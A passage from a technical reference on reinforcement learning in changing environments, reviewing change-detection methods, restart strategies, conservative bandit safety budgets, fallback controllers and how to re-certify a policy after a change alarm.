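MBCD has no regret bound for the learner as a whole. Alami and colleagues derive one for R-BOCPD-UCRL2, which combines their restarted Bayesian detector with an existing learner, UCRL2. UCRL2 counts the outcomes of each action in each state and works out which MDPs are consistent with those counts. It then follows the policy that would earn the most reward in the most favourable of them. This leads it to keep trying little-used actions until the data can rule out that they are excellent.

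A separate detector monitors the next states that follow each state-action pair. When any detector raises an alarm, the learner erases its counts for all pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

34 × diam × S × √(A × N × T × log(T/δ)) + the sum of the detection delays,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, N the number of changes and T the number of time steps. The diameter, diam, is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the fastest policy, for the worst pair of states in any segment.

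Apart from the delays, this regret grows with the square root of T. Alami and colleagues give rates of T^(2/3) and T^(3/4) for two earlier sliding-window methods. Ignoring constants, the three rates give 1,000, 10,000 and about 32,000 over a million steps. In simulated MDPs with random change-points, their learner earned almost as much as a version of UCRL2 that was given every change-point in advance.

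The delay term has two problems. First, each delay is roughly log(N/δ) divided by the KL divergence between the old and new transition probabilities. If only the rewards change, this divergence is zero, so the bound is infinite and the detectors cannot detect the change. Second, the delay is measured in observations of the pair that changed. UCRL2 gradually stops choosing actions that look bad, so it may take a very long time to collect enough observations of a pair that has become good. If the policy never visits the pair, the change is dormant.

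### A detector that almost never triggers

Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo announced a bound of order √T in 2021 for a method called MASTER, although Alami and colleagues describe their own later bound as the first. MASTER works with many different base learners and needs no information about the number of changes. It runs copies of the base learner for randomly scheduled periods of different lengths and monitors their rewards. In a fixed environment, the base learner can lose only a limited amount of reward, so MASTER restarts if the loss is clearly above that limit.

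The test needs a wide margin to avoid false alarms. MASTER multiplies the limit on average regret by at least 6 × (log₂ T + 1) × log(T/δ), which is about 1,400 for 50,000 episodes and δ = 0.05. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the limit is as low as 0.001 per episode, the average loss would have to exceed 1.4 to trigger a restart, which is impossible because the loss can't exceed 1.

In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024), Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli found that MASTER's detector is ineffective for runs of up to at least 1.24 billion rounds, so in practice MASTER restarts at random. In experiments on bandit problems, methods with quickest-detection tests detected the changes and performed better. For full MDPs, Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER would need more than 10^19 episodes before its detector could trigger, even in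 their simplest test problems.

They also report an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. MASTER divides time into blocks, and at the start of each block it flips a series of independent coins to decide when copies of the base learner will run. The proof needs the probability that a suitable copy starts soon after a change, given that the block hasn't ended, but it uses the original probability of the coin flip. A copy can trigger the alarm that ends the block, so whether the block is still running depends on earlier flips. Given that it is still running, the flips no longer have their original probabilities and are no longer independent.

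Gerogiannis and colleagues show that dropping the condition doesn't repair the calculation, and they doubt that there is an easy fix. The bound could still be true, but it would need a different proof. Later work depends on the bound. For example, *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, can imitate MASTER, and uses MASTER's bound to derive a regret bound for them.

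### Separate episodes for detection

DARLING, the alternative that Gerogiannis and colleagues propose, tests for changes in the environment directly and keeps detection apart from learning.

1. In ordinary episodes, the base learner acts and learns as usual.
2. At regular intervals, a probing episode replaces the learner's choices with actions drawn uniformly at random. The data from this episode go only to the detector.
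3. For every combination of state, action and step, the detector keeps one stream of rewards. It also keeps a stream for each possible next state, which records a 1 when that state follows and a 0 when it doesn't.
4. If a test on any stream raises an alarm, DARLING resets the base learner and clears all the streams at the end of the episode.

With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, there are 400 reward streams and 4,000 transition streams. For problems with too many states to list, a second version assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. It needs to probe only enough state-action pairs to cover all d directions of the feature space.

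DARLING requires a detector that keeps the chance of a false alarm within T episodes to at most δ_F and the chance of a late alarm to at most δ_D. The detector must do this using only on the order of log(T/(δ_F × δ_D)) observations before the change, as a baseline, and the same order after it. Any detector that meets these conditions works, including the generalized likelihood ratio test and a generalized form of Shiryaev–Roberts.

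The paper also proves a limit on what any learner can achieve. For every algorithm there is a piecewise-stationary environment in which its regret is at least of order

√(S × A × H³ × N × T),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, N the number of changes and T now the number of episodes.

The proof divides the run into N + 1 equal segments and uses the same kind of problem in each. The learner decides when to leave a waiting state, moves down a tree of states and takes an action at a leaf, which leads to a good or a bad final state with nearly equal probability. One combination of time, leaf and action is slightly better than the rest, and the proof chooses it to be the one the learner is expected to try least often. Finding it in a segment of about T/N episodes adds regret of order √(S A H³ T/N). Summing over N segments gives a lower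 bound of order √(S A H³ N T). With a suitable base learner, DARLING's regret matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, if two assumptions hold.

**Reachability** requires random actions to reach every state at every step with probability at least p_m, for some p_m above zero. This probability can be tiny. If reaching a state takes ten correct choices in a row, each among four actions, random actions reach it about once in a million episodes.

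Changes must be far enough apart for the detector to find one and then collect a new baseline before the next. If changes come faster, the regret bound doesn't apply.

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on ten simulated problems over 50,000 episodes. Changes occurred at random and averaged up to 659 in the hardest setting, compared with 5 and 20 in two earlier studies. DARLING earned the highest total reward in every piecewise-stationary setting and also did well under gradual drift. The researchers note that almost all of these tests violated the assumptions.

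The probing schedule makes these results hard to interpret. The theory sets the share of probing episodes at

α = √(k × S × A × H) / (2 × √T × (log T)²),

where k is 1 at the start and rises by 1 with each restart, and the paper states that the experiments used this formula. In the problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, it gives one probe in about 2,600 episodes until the first alarm, or about 19 probes in the whole run. At each step, a probe samples one of 40 state-action pairs, so the average reward stream would collect about half an observation in 50,000 episodes. No test can detect a change from that. To collect 14 observations per stream, the run would have to last about 500 million episodes.

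In the hardest setting, segments averaged 76 episodes, so most would have ended without a probe. If the experiments followed the formula as printed, detection can't have contributed much in problems of this size, and the high rewards probably came more from the base learner. DARLING's schedule needs far fewer episodes than MASTER's test, but still many more than the experiments had.

### Why rare probes slow detection

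In the running example, CUSUM needs about 14 observations to reach a threshold of 6.9. If only one episode in ten is a probe, and only probes reveal the change, those observations take about 140 episodes instead of 14. The certified policy falls short of its requirement by 0.10 per episode, so the total shortfall before the alarm grows from 1.4 to 14.

Rare probes also give the detector fewer chances to raise a false alarm. To keep the ARL at 1,000 episodes, the test needs to run for an average of only 100 probes before a false alarm, so the threshold can drop to about 4.6. This shortens the delay to about 92 episodes, which is still more than six times as long.

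The detection delay is longer still for a learner like DARLING, because a probe doesn't sample every stream. The probability that it samples a given stream may be as low as p_m/A. With four actions and p_m = 0.1, that is one probe in 40, which raises the delay at the original threshold from 140 episodes to about 5,500.

### Choosing the data before learning

Some learners can't probe because they work from existing records. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) developed a test for that situation in *Testing stationarity and change point detection in reinforcement learning*. It looks for the longest recent stretch of data without a change, and the learner then trains only on that stretch.

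The test compares estimates of the optimal Q-function, which gives the expected discounted reward for taking an action in a state and acting optimally from then on. For each possible change-point in a window of data, it estimates the Q-function once from the data before that point and once from the data after it. If a fraction f of the window lies before the point, the test computes

√(f × (1 − f)) × the average absolute difference between the two estimates

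and keeps the largest value over all the points it tries. The square root gives less weight to points near the ends of the window, where one of the estimates rests on little data. A bootstrap then shows how large the statistic would typically be without a change.

The procedure starts with a short window that ends at the present and repeatedly extends it further back. When a window first fails the test, the learner uses the last one that passed. In simulations with abrupt changes, policies trained this way earned about as much as policies trained with the true change-points, and much more than policies trained on all the data.

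In a simulation with a change halfway through, Li and colleagues also found that a window starting exactly at the change failed the test too often. All its data came from the new regime, but the first few states still reflected the old one. The estimated change-point therefore tended to be about five time points late, which discards some good data but keeps out data from the old regime.

Li and colleagues applied the method to the 2018 Intern Health Study, which followed junior doctors in the United States for 26 weeks. Each week, each participant had a 1/4 probability of receiving physical activity suggestions from a phone app. The aim was to learn when a suggestion increases a person's step count. They trained policies on the first 22 weeks and used data from the last four to estimate how well those policies would have done.

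| Specialty | Participants | Change found | Effect of using only the recent window, in steps per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | 141 | Yes | About 130 to 170 more |
| Paediatrics | 211 | Yes, probably two | About 40 to 110 fewer |
| Family practice | 125 | No | None, since the window was the full record |

The gain in emergency medicine is about 2 percent of the daily total. This is an estimate from old records, because nobody used the new policies on participants. In paediatrics, conditions seem to have changed and then changed back. The early weeks resembled the latest ones, so discarding them threw away useful data. MBCD's stored models are meant for this pattern, but they need far more data than a few months of weekly records provide.

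### Keeping part of what the learner knows

A restart can also keep some of what the learner knew about the old regime. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) starts from RestartQ-UCB, which restarts on a schedule. At each restart, RestartQ-UCB sets every Q-value to its theoretical maximum. Every action then looks excellent until the learner has tried it, so the learner has to explore everything again.

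Their partial restart raises each Q-value only by the most that the true optimal value could have changed. This amount is at most

Δ_r + ½ × Δ_p × (the largest optimal Q-value at later steps),

where Δ_r and Δ_p limit the total change in rewards and in transition probabilities over the run. If the old values were accurate and the change is small, actions that used to be clearly bad still look bad after the restart, and the learner doesn't waste time on them. The user must know Δ_r and Δ_p, however, and Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. If the user plays safe with high values, a partial restart becomes almost a full one.

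Their adaptive restart rule uses a comparison of rewards over windows of equal length to determine when to restart. Suppose that a window in the running example is 100 episodes. The policy earned 40 in the first window, while it was still being learned, and 70 in its best window, but it now earns 50 per window. With n windows left, continuing would earn 50n and restarting would earn 40 + 70(n − 1), so restarting is better if more than 1.5 windows remain. The rule assumes that the new regime allows rewards as high as the old one did, and it misses any change that doesn't lower the reward.

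The third version, the selective restart, changes only the Q-values along the path that led to a surprising result. Nonaka and colleagues tested the methods on random MDPs and on a "combination lock", where only a long sequence of correct actions earns a high reward. Compared with RestartQ-UCB, partial and adaptive restarts together reduced regret by 45 percent in the lock with abrupt changes and by 74 percent in the random MDPs. Selective restarts with a different base learner reduced it by 91 percent in the same lock. The tests covered two kinds of environment with five trials each, so these figures may not carry over to other problems. The selective version also began to lose reward in longer runs.

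### Low regret with unsafe policies

All these learners aim for a high total reward rather than for keeping every deployed policy above a required level. Suppose the environment in the running example jumps ten times in 50,000 episodes. After each jump, a restarting learner earns 0.50 per episode for the 14 episodes before the alarm, then 0.40 on average for 100 episodes while it learns again, and 0.70 from then on. Its regret is about 33 per jump and 330 in total, less than 1 percent of the 35,000 that the best policies would have earned. But it spends 114 episodes after each jump, or 1,140 in total, below the required level of 0.60.

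The fallback policy earns 0.60 throughout and never falls below the requirement. Its regret is 0.10 per episode, or 5,000 in total, about 15 times that of the learner that breaks the requirement ten times.

Regret bounds of order √T don't prevent a learner from deploying bad policies, however long the run. In a million episodes, a learner could deploy a policy with a return of zero 1,000 times and add only 700 to its regret, an average of less than 0.001 per episode. A certificate limits the chance of deploying a bad policy at all, so small losses in other episodes can't offset a large one.

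Methods that reduce regret can make safety worse. UCRL2 and RestartQ-UCB choose actions by an upper bound on their possible reward, so after a restart they favour the actions with the least data. A safety test uses a lower bound, so it would reject a policy built on those actions because they have too little data. Safety-constrained bandit algorithms restrict such exploration, but the learners described here do not.

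DARLING's probing episodes take this furthest, because their actions are chosen without using even what the learner has already learned. In the diabetes example, a probe would be a day on which the calculator picked each insulin dose at random from the permitted range. Even if the policy in service has a valid certificate, the random policy that replaces it for the day has none and would almost certainly fail the test.

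## What acts between the change and the next certificate

Between a jump and the next certificate, the old policy acts first and then, once the alarm sounds, the fallback policy. (Calculations on the running example and other invented numbers are again this reference's own.)

### Exposure before the alarm

The expected harm before the alarm is the detection delay multiplied by the shortfall per episode, or about 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 units of return in the running example. The delay has a standard deviation of about 7 episodes across runs.

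A larger jump costs more per episode, but the detector finds it sooner. Suppose the policy used to exceed its requirement by a margin m, and its mean return falls by s. With a detector that adapts to the size of the jump, the expected harm is roughly

2σ² × log(ARL) × (s − m)/s²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the returns. This is largest when s is twice the margin. The running example has a margin of 0.10 and a fall of 0.20, so 1.4 is the worst case. A fall of 0.15 or 0.30 costs about 1.2, and a fall of 0.10 or less costs nothing, because the policy still meets its requirement. Doubling the margin halves the worst case.

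Multiplying delay by shortfall makes sense only if losses can be added across episodes. If the jump raises the chance of a crash to 1 in 100 per episode, the chance of at least one crash in 14 episodes is 13 percent, and later good episodes don't undo a crash.

### When the jump harms the fallback too

The running example assumes that the fallback policy still earns 0.60 after the jump. Suppose instead that both policies rely on the same damaged sensor, and the fallback's mean return drops to 0.45. The old policy still earns 0.50, so switching to the fallback when the alarm fires lowers the mean return by 0.05 per episode.

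Whether the fallback has failed depends on whether the requirement is absolute or relative. An absolute requirement is a fixed number, such as 0.60, and the fallback now violates it. Under a relative requirement, the learner must do at least as well as the fallback would in the current environment. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) draws the same distinction between a baseline value and the performance of a baseline policy.

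Running the fallback after any jump meets a relative requirement to perform at least as well as the fallback. This guarantees only that the learner does no worse than it would have done without learning. The fallback meets an absolute requirement only if it still reaches the required level after the jump, which needs separate evidence.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh aim to improve on the policy already in use, but they set the required level at a fixed number, that policy's estimated performance. After a jump, that number may be out of date. If no policy can achieve more than 0.55 in the new regime, a requirement of 0.60 rules out every candidate, including those that would improve on the fallback. SPIN compares the candidate with the safe policy directly, but after a jump that comparison needs new data on both policies.

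An absolute level can also change with the environment. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that enters a country with different traffic laws. Its algorithm estimates the required level from a window containing a fixed share of the episodes so far, always the most recent ones. If the share is one half and the jump comes after episode 200, the window still contains old data until episode 400. The paper's guarantee limits the total violation over T episodes to roughly the square root of T, and a surplus in one episode can offset a violation in another.

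### Fallbacks that are safe by design

The Simplex architecture is a standard way for control engineers to provide a trusted fallback. As *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes it, a high-performance controller normally acts, and a decision module switches to a high-assurance controller if the first one's actions may become unsafe. Engineers design the high-assurance controller to stabilise the system and keep it safe, if necessary at the expense of performance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this architecture for systems with learned components, because changing environments and incomplete models leave risks that testing and verification before deployment can't remove.

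The evidence for such a fallback is a proof about a model of the system, so it doesn't depend on past returns. The proof still holds after an abrupt change only if the model allows for that change. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 25 metres to stop on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.8, but about 100 metres on a surface with a coefficient of 0.2. A fallback that starts braking 40 metres before an obstacle will stop in time on the asphalt but crash on the more slippery surface. A fallback designed for coefficients as low as 0.2 would be safe on both, but it would have to take over much earlier.

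The switch must also come while recovery is still possible. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) discusses a similar case, a car that drives from dry asphalt onto a slippery patch. It requires the designers to show, among other things, that the decision module detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the car within its safe states. They must also analyse any sensors, power supplies and processors that the two controllers share, since one fault could disable both.

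*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) supports several fallback controllers, each able to recover the system from a different set of states. The method computes these sets for the current conditions while the system runs, and it can switch between fallbacks. It kept the system safe in simulation, but tests on a physical vehicle revealed effects missing from the model, which required adding safety margins.

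### Fallbacks with only a good record

Many fallbacks have no such proof. People trust them because they have worked well so far, as a doctor trusts a dosing rule after using it for years. This evidence has the same weakness as the lapsed certificate, because it also comes from the old environment. A sudden illness that changes how a patient responds to insulin can make both the learned policy and the doctor's rule wrong at the same time.

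The learner should therefore keep monitoring after the alarm. If the fallback's mean return drops from 0.60 to 0.45, CUSUM needs about 25 episodes of the fallback's returns to detect the drop. The learner loses 3.7 units of return over those episodes, on top of the 1.4 lost before the first alarm. The second alarm is useful only if there is another option, such as stopping the machine or calling a person.

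Occasional trial runs of the fallback before the change would show that it still worked in the old environment, but not how well it would work in the new one. Choosing a fallback that shares few components with the learned policy helps more, because a single fault is then less likely to affect both.

### A safety budget for exploration

Mukherjee (2022), in *Safety Aware Changepoint Detection for Piecewise i.i.d. Bandits*, combines a fallback with change detection in bandit problems. The motivating example is a start-up that chooses which advert to show each visitor. One advert, the default action, has a good record. The start-up may try others, but its total revenue must stay close to what the default would have earned:

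sum of X_I(s) over s = 1, …, t ≥ (1 − α) × sum of X_0(s) over s = 1, …, t, for every round t.

X_I(s) is the reward of the action chosen in round s, and X_0(s) is the reward of the default action. The risk parameter α is the share of the default's reward that the learner may risk. With α = 0.1, the learner's total reward must be at least 90 percent of the default's.

Yifan Wu and colleagues introduced this kind of constraint in 2016 for environments that don't change. Some later work, such as *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020), assumes that the default's reward is constant and known. In Mukherjee's setting, the default's mean reward may jump along with the others, and the learner has to estimate it. The requirement is therefore relative to the default and falls when the default gets worse.

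In each round, the algorithm does the following.

1. It picks a candidate action, the one with the highest upper confidence bound on its mean reward.
2. It calculates a safety budget. This is the sum of the lower confidence bounds for the actions played so far and for the candidate, minus (1 − α) times the default's upper confidence bound for every round.
3. If the budget is zero or more, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the default.
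4. It tests every action's rewards for a change. If it finds one, it erases past data and resets the budget to zero.

Playing the default builds up a surplus that the learner can later use to explore. Suppose the default earns 0.60 and α is 0.1, and ignore the uncertainty in the estimates. The constraint then requires 0.54 per round, so each round of the default adds 0.06 to the budget. Trying an action that earns 0.40 uses up 0.14, the surplus from a little more than two rounds of the default. The paper defines the budget cautiously, with the candidate's lower bound, but prints an upper bound in the formula for one of its algorithms. The printed formula would allow exploration before the surplus was large enough to cover it.

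The change test splits an action's rewards at every possible point and declares a change if the confidence intervals for the means before and after the split don't overlap. It works without prior information about either regime, but it is slow. At δ = 0.05, detecting a fall of 0.20 takes about 1,400 observations on each side of the jump, whereas CUSUM, given both distributions, takes about 14 after the jump. Mukherjee acknowledges that generalized likelihood ratio tests perform better, but uses the simpler test because the aim is to derive bounds for the safety-constrained problem.

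The algorithm has two versions. Safe Global Restart (SGR) assumes that every action's mean changes at once, so when it detects a change in one action, it erases the data on all of them. Safe Local Restart (SLR) allows some means to stay the same and erases data only for the action in which it detects a change. It also probes every action from time to time to catch dormant changes, but only when the budget allows.

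This safety restriction can delay detection, because the learner plays only the default while the budget is negative and so collects no data on the other actions. The bound on the detection delay therefore includes a term proportional to 1/(α × μ_0), where μ_0 is the default's mean reward. With a stricter constraint (a smaller α), a change in another action may go unnoticed for longer.

### What the budget costs

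When all the gaps between means are equally small, the regret over T rounds with K actions and G changes is at most of order

G × K × √(K × T × log T) + G × log T/(α × μ_0) for SGR,

G × √(K × T × log T) + G × log T/(α × μ_0) for SLR,

where μ_0 is now the default's lowest mean in any segment. The second term is the price of the constraint. Ignoring constants, with 8,000 rounds and a default that earns 0.35, it comes to about 37 per change at α = 0.7 and about 257 at α = 0.1. Mukherjee also derives a lower bound for the case of one change halfway through, which contains the same term. SGR's regret matches that bound up to a factor of K × √(log T).

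Like DARLING's bound, these assume that changes are far enough apart. The main simulations had six actions, including the default, and changes every 2,000 rounds. Even for the largest jump possible with rewards between 0 and 1, the assumption requires at least 3,000 rounds between changes, so the theory doesn't cover these simulations.

SGR and SLR nevertheless had about as little regret as learners that restart but have no safety constraint. A conservative algorithm without change detection did much worse, because it always chose the default. In a test based on film ratings, with 30 films as the actions and a different group of users after each change, SLR had the lowest regret. Mukherjee attributes this to the films' mean ratings being close to one another and to the default's.

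The main simulations used α = 0.7, which protects only 30 percent of the default's reward. Where the default earned 0.35 per round, the learner had to average only about 0.105. In a smaller simulation that varied α, SLR's regret was high when the constraint was strict. The experiments therefore show that a loose constraint adds little regret, but a certificate normally has to protect much more than 30 percent of the default's reward.

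### Bad episodes within a good total

A constraint on a running total can hold even while every recent episode is bad. If the learner in the running example had to satisfy such a constraint with α = 0.1 and the fallback policy as the default, its returns would have to average at least 0.54. By the time of the jump, the certified policy has built up a surplus of 200 × (0.70 − 0.54) = 32. After the jump, it earns 0.04 less than the required average per episode, so it could act for another 800 episodes before breaking the constraint. Even a policy that earned nothing after the jump could act for 59 episodes.

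Resetting the budget when the alarm sounds stops the learner from using the old surplus in the new regime. Mukherjee resets it to simplify the analysis and notes that the surplus could carry over in practice. The reset doesn't help before the alarm, and it also erases any debt the learner has built up.

The budget can be wrong during the detection delay. It counts a lower bound on each action's reward, estimated partly from rewards before the jump, so the budget may still be positive after the true total has broken the constraint. The paper's theorems for changing environments bound regret and the detection delay, but not constraint violations during that delay. The paper also restates a constraint guarantee from Wu and colleagues, which applies to a fixed environment.

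Checking the constraint less often weakens it further. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* considers checks at set times, such as a manager's review every few days, so the total reward may fall too low between reviews. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) instead requires the expected reward to stay above a minimum in every round. This is closer to the guarantee a certificate provides, but the method assumes a fixed environment, and its confidence bounds would be out of date after an abrupt change.

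A running total may suit an advertiser, whose good months can offset bad ones, but not a diabetes patient, for whom a month of good blood sugar can't make up for a dangerous night.

### Keeping constraints while adapting

Some learners keep adapting in the live environment after a change instead of handing over to a fallback. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) tests how well such learners keep to safety constraints. It assumes that the learner knows when each change occurs, so there is no detection delay.

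The experiments used three simulated robots. A cheetah and a four-legged ant had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Every million steps, they lost legs or had them repaired. A robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug, and its task changed every two million steps. Each step the cheetah took above the speed limit had a cost of 1, and the arm's cost was the mug's tilt in degrees.

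The main methods combined the following components:

- **PPO** is a standard learning algorithm that ignores safety costs.
- **CPO** restricts each policy update so that the expected cost stays within a limit.
- **CPPO-PID** adds a penalty for costs to PPO and adjusts its size automatically.
- **Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** discourages changes to the neural network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks, so that the learner forgets less.
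- **Safe EWC**, the researchers' own method, combines PPO and EWC and subtracts five times the cost from the reward.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: total cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

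Remembering old tasks didn't make PPO safe. CPO kept costs down in the cheetah task but forgot the most between visits to the same task. Safe EWC had the lowest cost for the cheetah and the ant. With the arm, it avoided the mug much better than CPO but completed only 14 percent of its tasks, compared with 85 percent for CPO.

A learner can also have a low cost because it does very little, as when the cheetah runs too slowly to break the speed limit or the arm stays too far from the mug to tip it over. In the cheetah task, a method that replayed old experience had a cost of only 667, mainly because it had barely learned to run, with a reward of 505.

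Violations rose just after changes even though the constraints stayed the same. CPO's cost jumped when the arm first switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned. Even an immediate alarm would therefore not protect a learner that then trained its new policy in the live environment.

Coursey and colleagues also tried a version of EWC that protects weights less if they were associated with high costs, so that the learner could unlearn unsafe behaviour. Its cost in the cheetah task was still 6,294. The results come from five runs per method and vary widely. Safe EWC's cost of 393, for example, has a standard deviation of 452. Coursey and colleagues treat safety as a limit on average cost, so none of the methods guarantees safe behaviour during a transition.

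### Tightening constraints before a change

LILAC+, a method from Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, tries to become more cautious before a change arrives. It describes the environment by a context, which in its driving experiments consists of the density of traffic, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the noise in the sensors. It predicts how the context will change and calculates

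ρ = required speed of adaptation/achievable speed of adaptation.

The required speed is the predicted change in context divided by the number of steps until that change. The achievable speed is based on the largest recent change after which the system returned to acceptable actions without using its fallback. If ρ, the ratio of required to achievable speed, is above 1, the environment may change faster than the learner can safely adapt, so LILAC+ tightens its constraints.

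LILAC+ combines this constraint with two others. The first adjusts safety rules to the context, for example by requiring a larger gap in dense traffic. The second divides the remaining safety budget over the remaining steps and allows less per step when the predicted risk or ρ is high. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit is normally 0.10 per step. If ρ is 2 and the user-set weight on excess ρ is 1, the limit falls to 0.05. If an action violates any of the three constraints, LILAC+ replaces it with an acceptable action or a fallback.

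Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge onto a motorway. The table shows averages over 30 runs with strong changes in traffic.

| Method | Steps with a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

LILAC+ had about two-thirds fewer violations than fixed constraints and earned 8 percent less reward. But fixed constraints alone achieved 98 percent of the total reduction in violations, so most of the benefit came from having constraints at all.

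The detector in these experiments reads the current context directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer it from noisy observations, and would be exposed to the new conditions in the meantime. The forecast is also a weak point because it uses the frequencies of past transitions and favours the current context. Before an unprecedented jump, it would predict little change, so ρ would stay low and this constraint would not tighten when the learner most needed it.

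Tomashevskiy's list of failure modes for LILAC+ includes abrupt changes outside the predictor's experience and cases where no safe fallback exists. The safety argument shows that LILAC+ chooses an action that satisfies its constraints if its predictions are accurate and a safe action is available. It doesn't show that a safe action will exist after an abrupt change.

A follow-up, *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), uses a neural network to infer the context from recent transitions instead of reading it directly from the simulator. The method determines the achievable adaptation from training runs, using the changes after which the violation rate returned to an acceptable level within a set time. In the same merging task, it mainly reduced violations in short periods around context changes.

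However, the traffic regime had a 50 percent chance of switching at every step, so segments lasted only two steps on average. A learner in that setting can observe thousands of changes during training and calibrate its response to them. A robot that has worked in one regime for months before its first collision has no earlier changes from which to calibrate its response.

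## Certifying a policy again after an alarm

The fallback policy keeps control until another policy passes a new safety test. As before, the learner has to test a candidate on episodes that it didn't use to choose the candidate. After an alarm it also has to work out which episodes describe the current environment. (Calculations on the running example and other invented numbers are again this reference's own, and they assume normal returns unless the text says otherwise.)

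### Two ways to spoil the sample

The first error is to include episodes from before the change. This is why the certified policy kept passing under the constant fit in the section on forecasts. Even a modest share of old data can make the test result wrong if the candidate is close to the limit. For example, suppose a candidate earns 0.58 now but would have earned 0.80 before the jump. If a quarter of its 400 test episodes are old, all 400 together average 0.635, and the candidate passes about 95 percent of the time, although the test is supposed to approve such a policy at most 5 percent of the time. Old data can also make a good candidate fail, such as a policy that works on a damaged arm but would have done badly on a healthy one.

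The second error is to treat the returns that set off the alarm as an ordinary sample, even though the detector stopped because they were extreme. This matters most after a false alarm, when the returns since the CUSUM statistic was last at zero look almost exactly like returns from the new regime, because only such a run could have reached the threshold. In the running example, the run is typically about 14 returns averaging 0.50, from a policy that still earns 0.70. With a known standard deviation, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. At a threshold of 6.9, this interval would miss the true mean in every false alarm, however long the run.

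Underestimating a policy is the safer mistake, but the same selection can also cause overestimation. Suppose a detector monitors a suspended policy for a rise in average return from 0.50 to 0.70, so that the learner can reinstate it. A typical false alarm comes with 14 returns that average 0.70. The t-test then gives a lower bound of about 0.605, which would certify a policy whose true average is 0.50.

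### Testing only on episodes after the alarm

The simplest remedy is to discard all returns up to and including the one that triggered the alarm. The alarm depends only on those returns, so if episodes are independent, the returns that follow are an ordinary sample from whichever regime is current. This is true even after a false alarm, when the current regime is still the old one. The learner therefore doesn't need to know whether the alarm was correct.

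The test requires the environment to stay fixed until it ends. If jumps arrive randomly, on average once per 1,000 episodes, the chance of another one during a 240-episode test is about 21 percent. The detector therefore has to keep running during the test, and a new alarm means restarting the test.

The retrained policy in the running example earns 0.70, which leaves a margin of 0.10 above the requirement. Hoeffding's inequality puts the lower bound below the average by

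√(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of test episodes. At δ = 0.05, this equals 0.10 when n is about 150. But with 150 episodes the policy passes only if its average return is at least 0.70, its true mean, which happens about half the time. Passing 95 percent of the time takes about 240 episodes, because the test then has room for an unlucky sample. If the learner knows nothing about the spread of the returns, it needs 600 to be sure of a 95 percent chance.

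Other bounds need different numbers of episodes:

| Bound | Episodes to pass half the time | Episodes to pass 95% of the time | Valid if checked after every episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 150 | 240 | No |
| Student's t | 13 | 45 | No |
| Empirical Bernstein | 155 | 215 | No |
| Confidence sequence using only the range | 380 | 520 | Yes |
| Confidence sequence from betting | 55 | 110 | Yes |

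The t-test needs the fewest episodes, but its normal approximation is least reliable in small samples. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance without that approximation, but adds a correction proportional to 1/n. At this margin the correction cancels most of the benefit of using the variance. At a margin of 0.05, passing half the time takes about 390 episodes with this bound, compared with 600 for Hoeffding.

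### Testing after every episode

When the fallback policy performs poorly, it is tempting to repeat the test after every episode and stop as soon as the candidate passes. Ramdas and colleagues describe the same habit in science, citing a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 percent admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. Repeated testing makes a false pass more likely. If a candidate's true mean is just below the required 0.60 and the learner applies an ordinary 5 percent t-test after every episode from the 20th to the 1,000th, the candidate passes at some point in about 30 percent of runs.

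If the learner plans a few checks in advance, it can divide δ among them. With five checks at 1 percent each, each check needs about 230 episodes instead of 150 for a margin of 0.10 under Hoeffding's inequality. A confidence sequence allows unlimited checks, because all its bounds hold at once with probability 1 − δ. It also lets the learner add episodes to a test that hasn't yet passed, which would invalidate a fixed-sample test.

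The betting version uses the same kind of bet as the e-detector for bounded returns, but it wins when returns exceed 0.60. After each return x, it multiplies the current wealth by

1 + λ(x − 0.60),

where the stake λ lies between 0 and 1/0.60. Turning one unit into 20 counts as a pass at δ = 0.05. For a policy with a mean of 0.70 and a beta distribution of returns, the best stake is about 1.6, and the logarithm of the wealth then grows by about 0.10 per episode. That takes 30 episodes to reach log 20. Spreading the first unit over ten stakes raises this to about 55.

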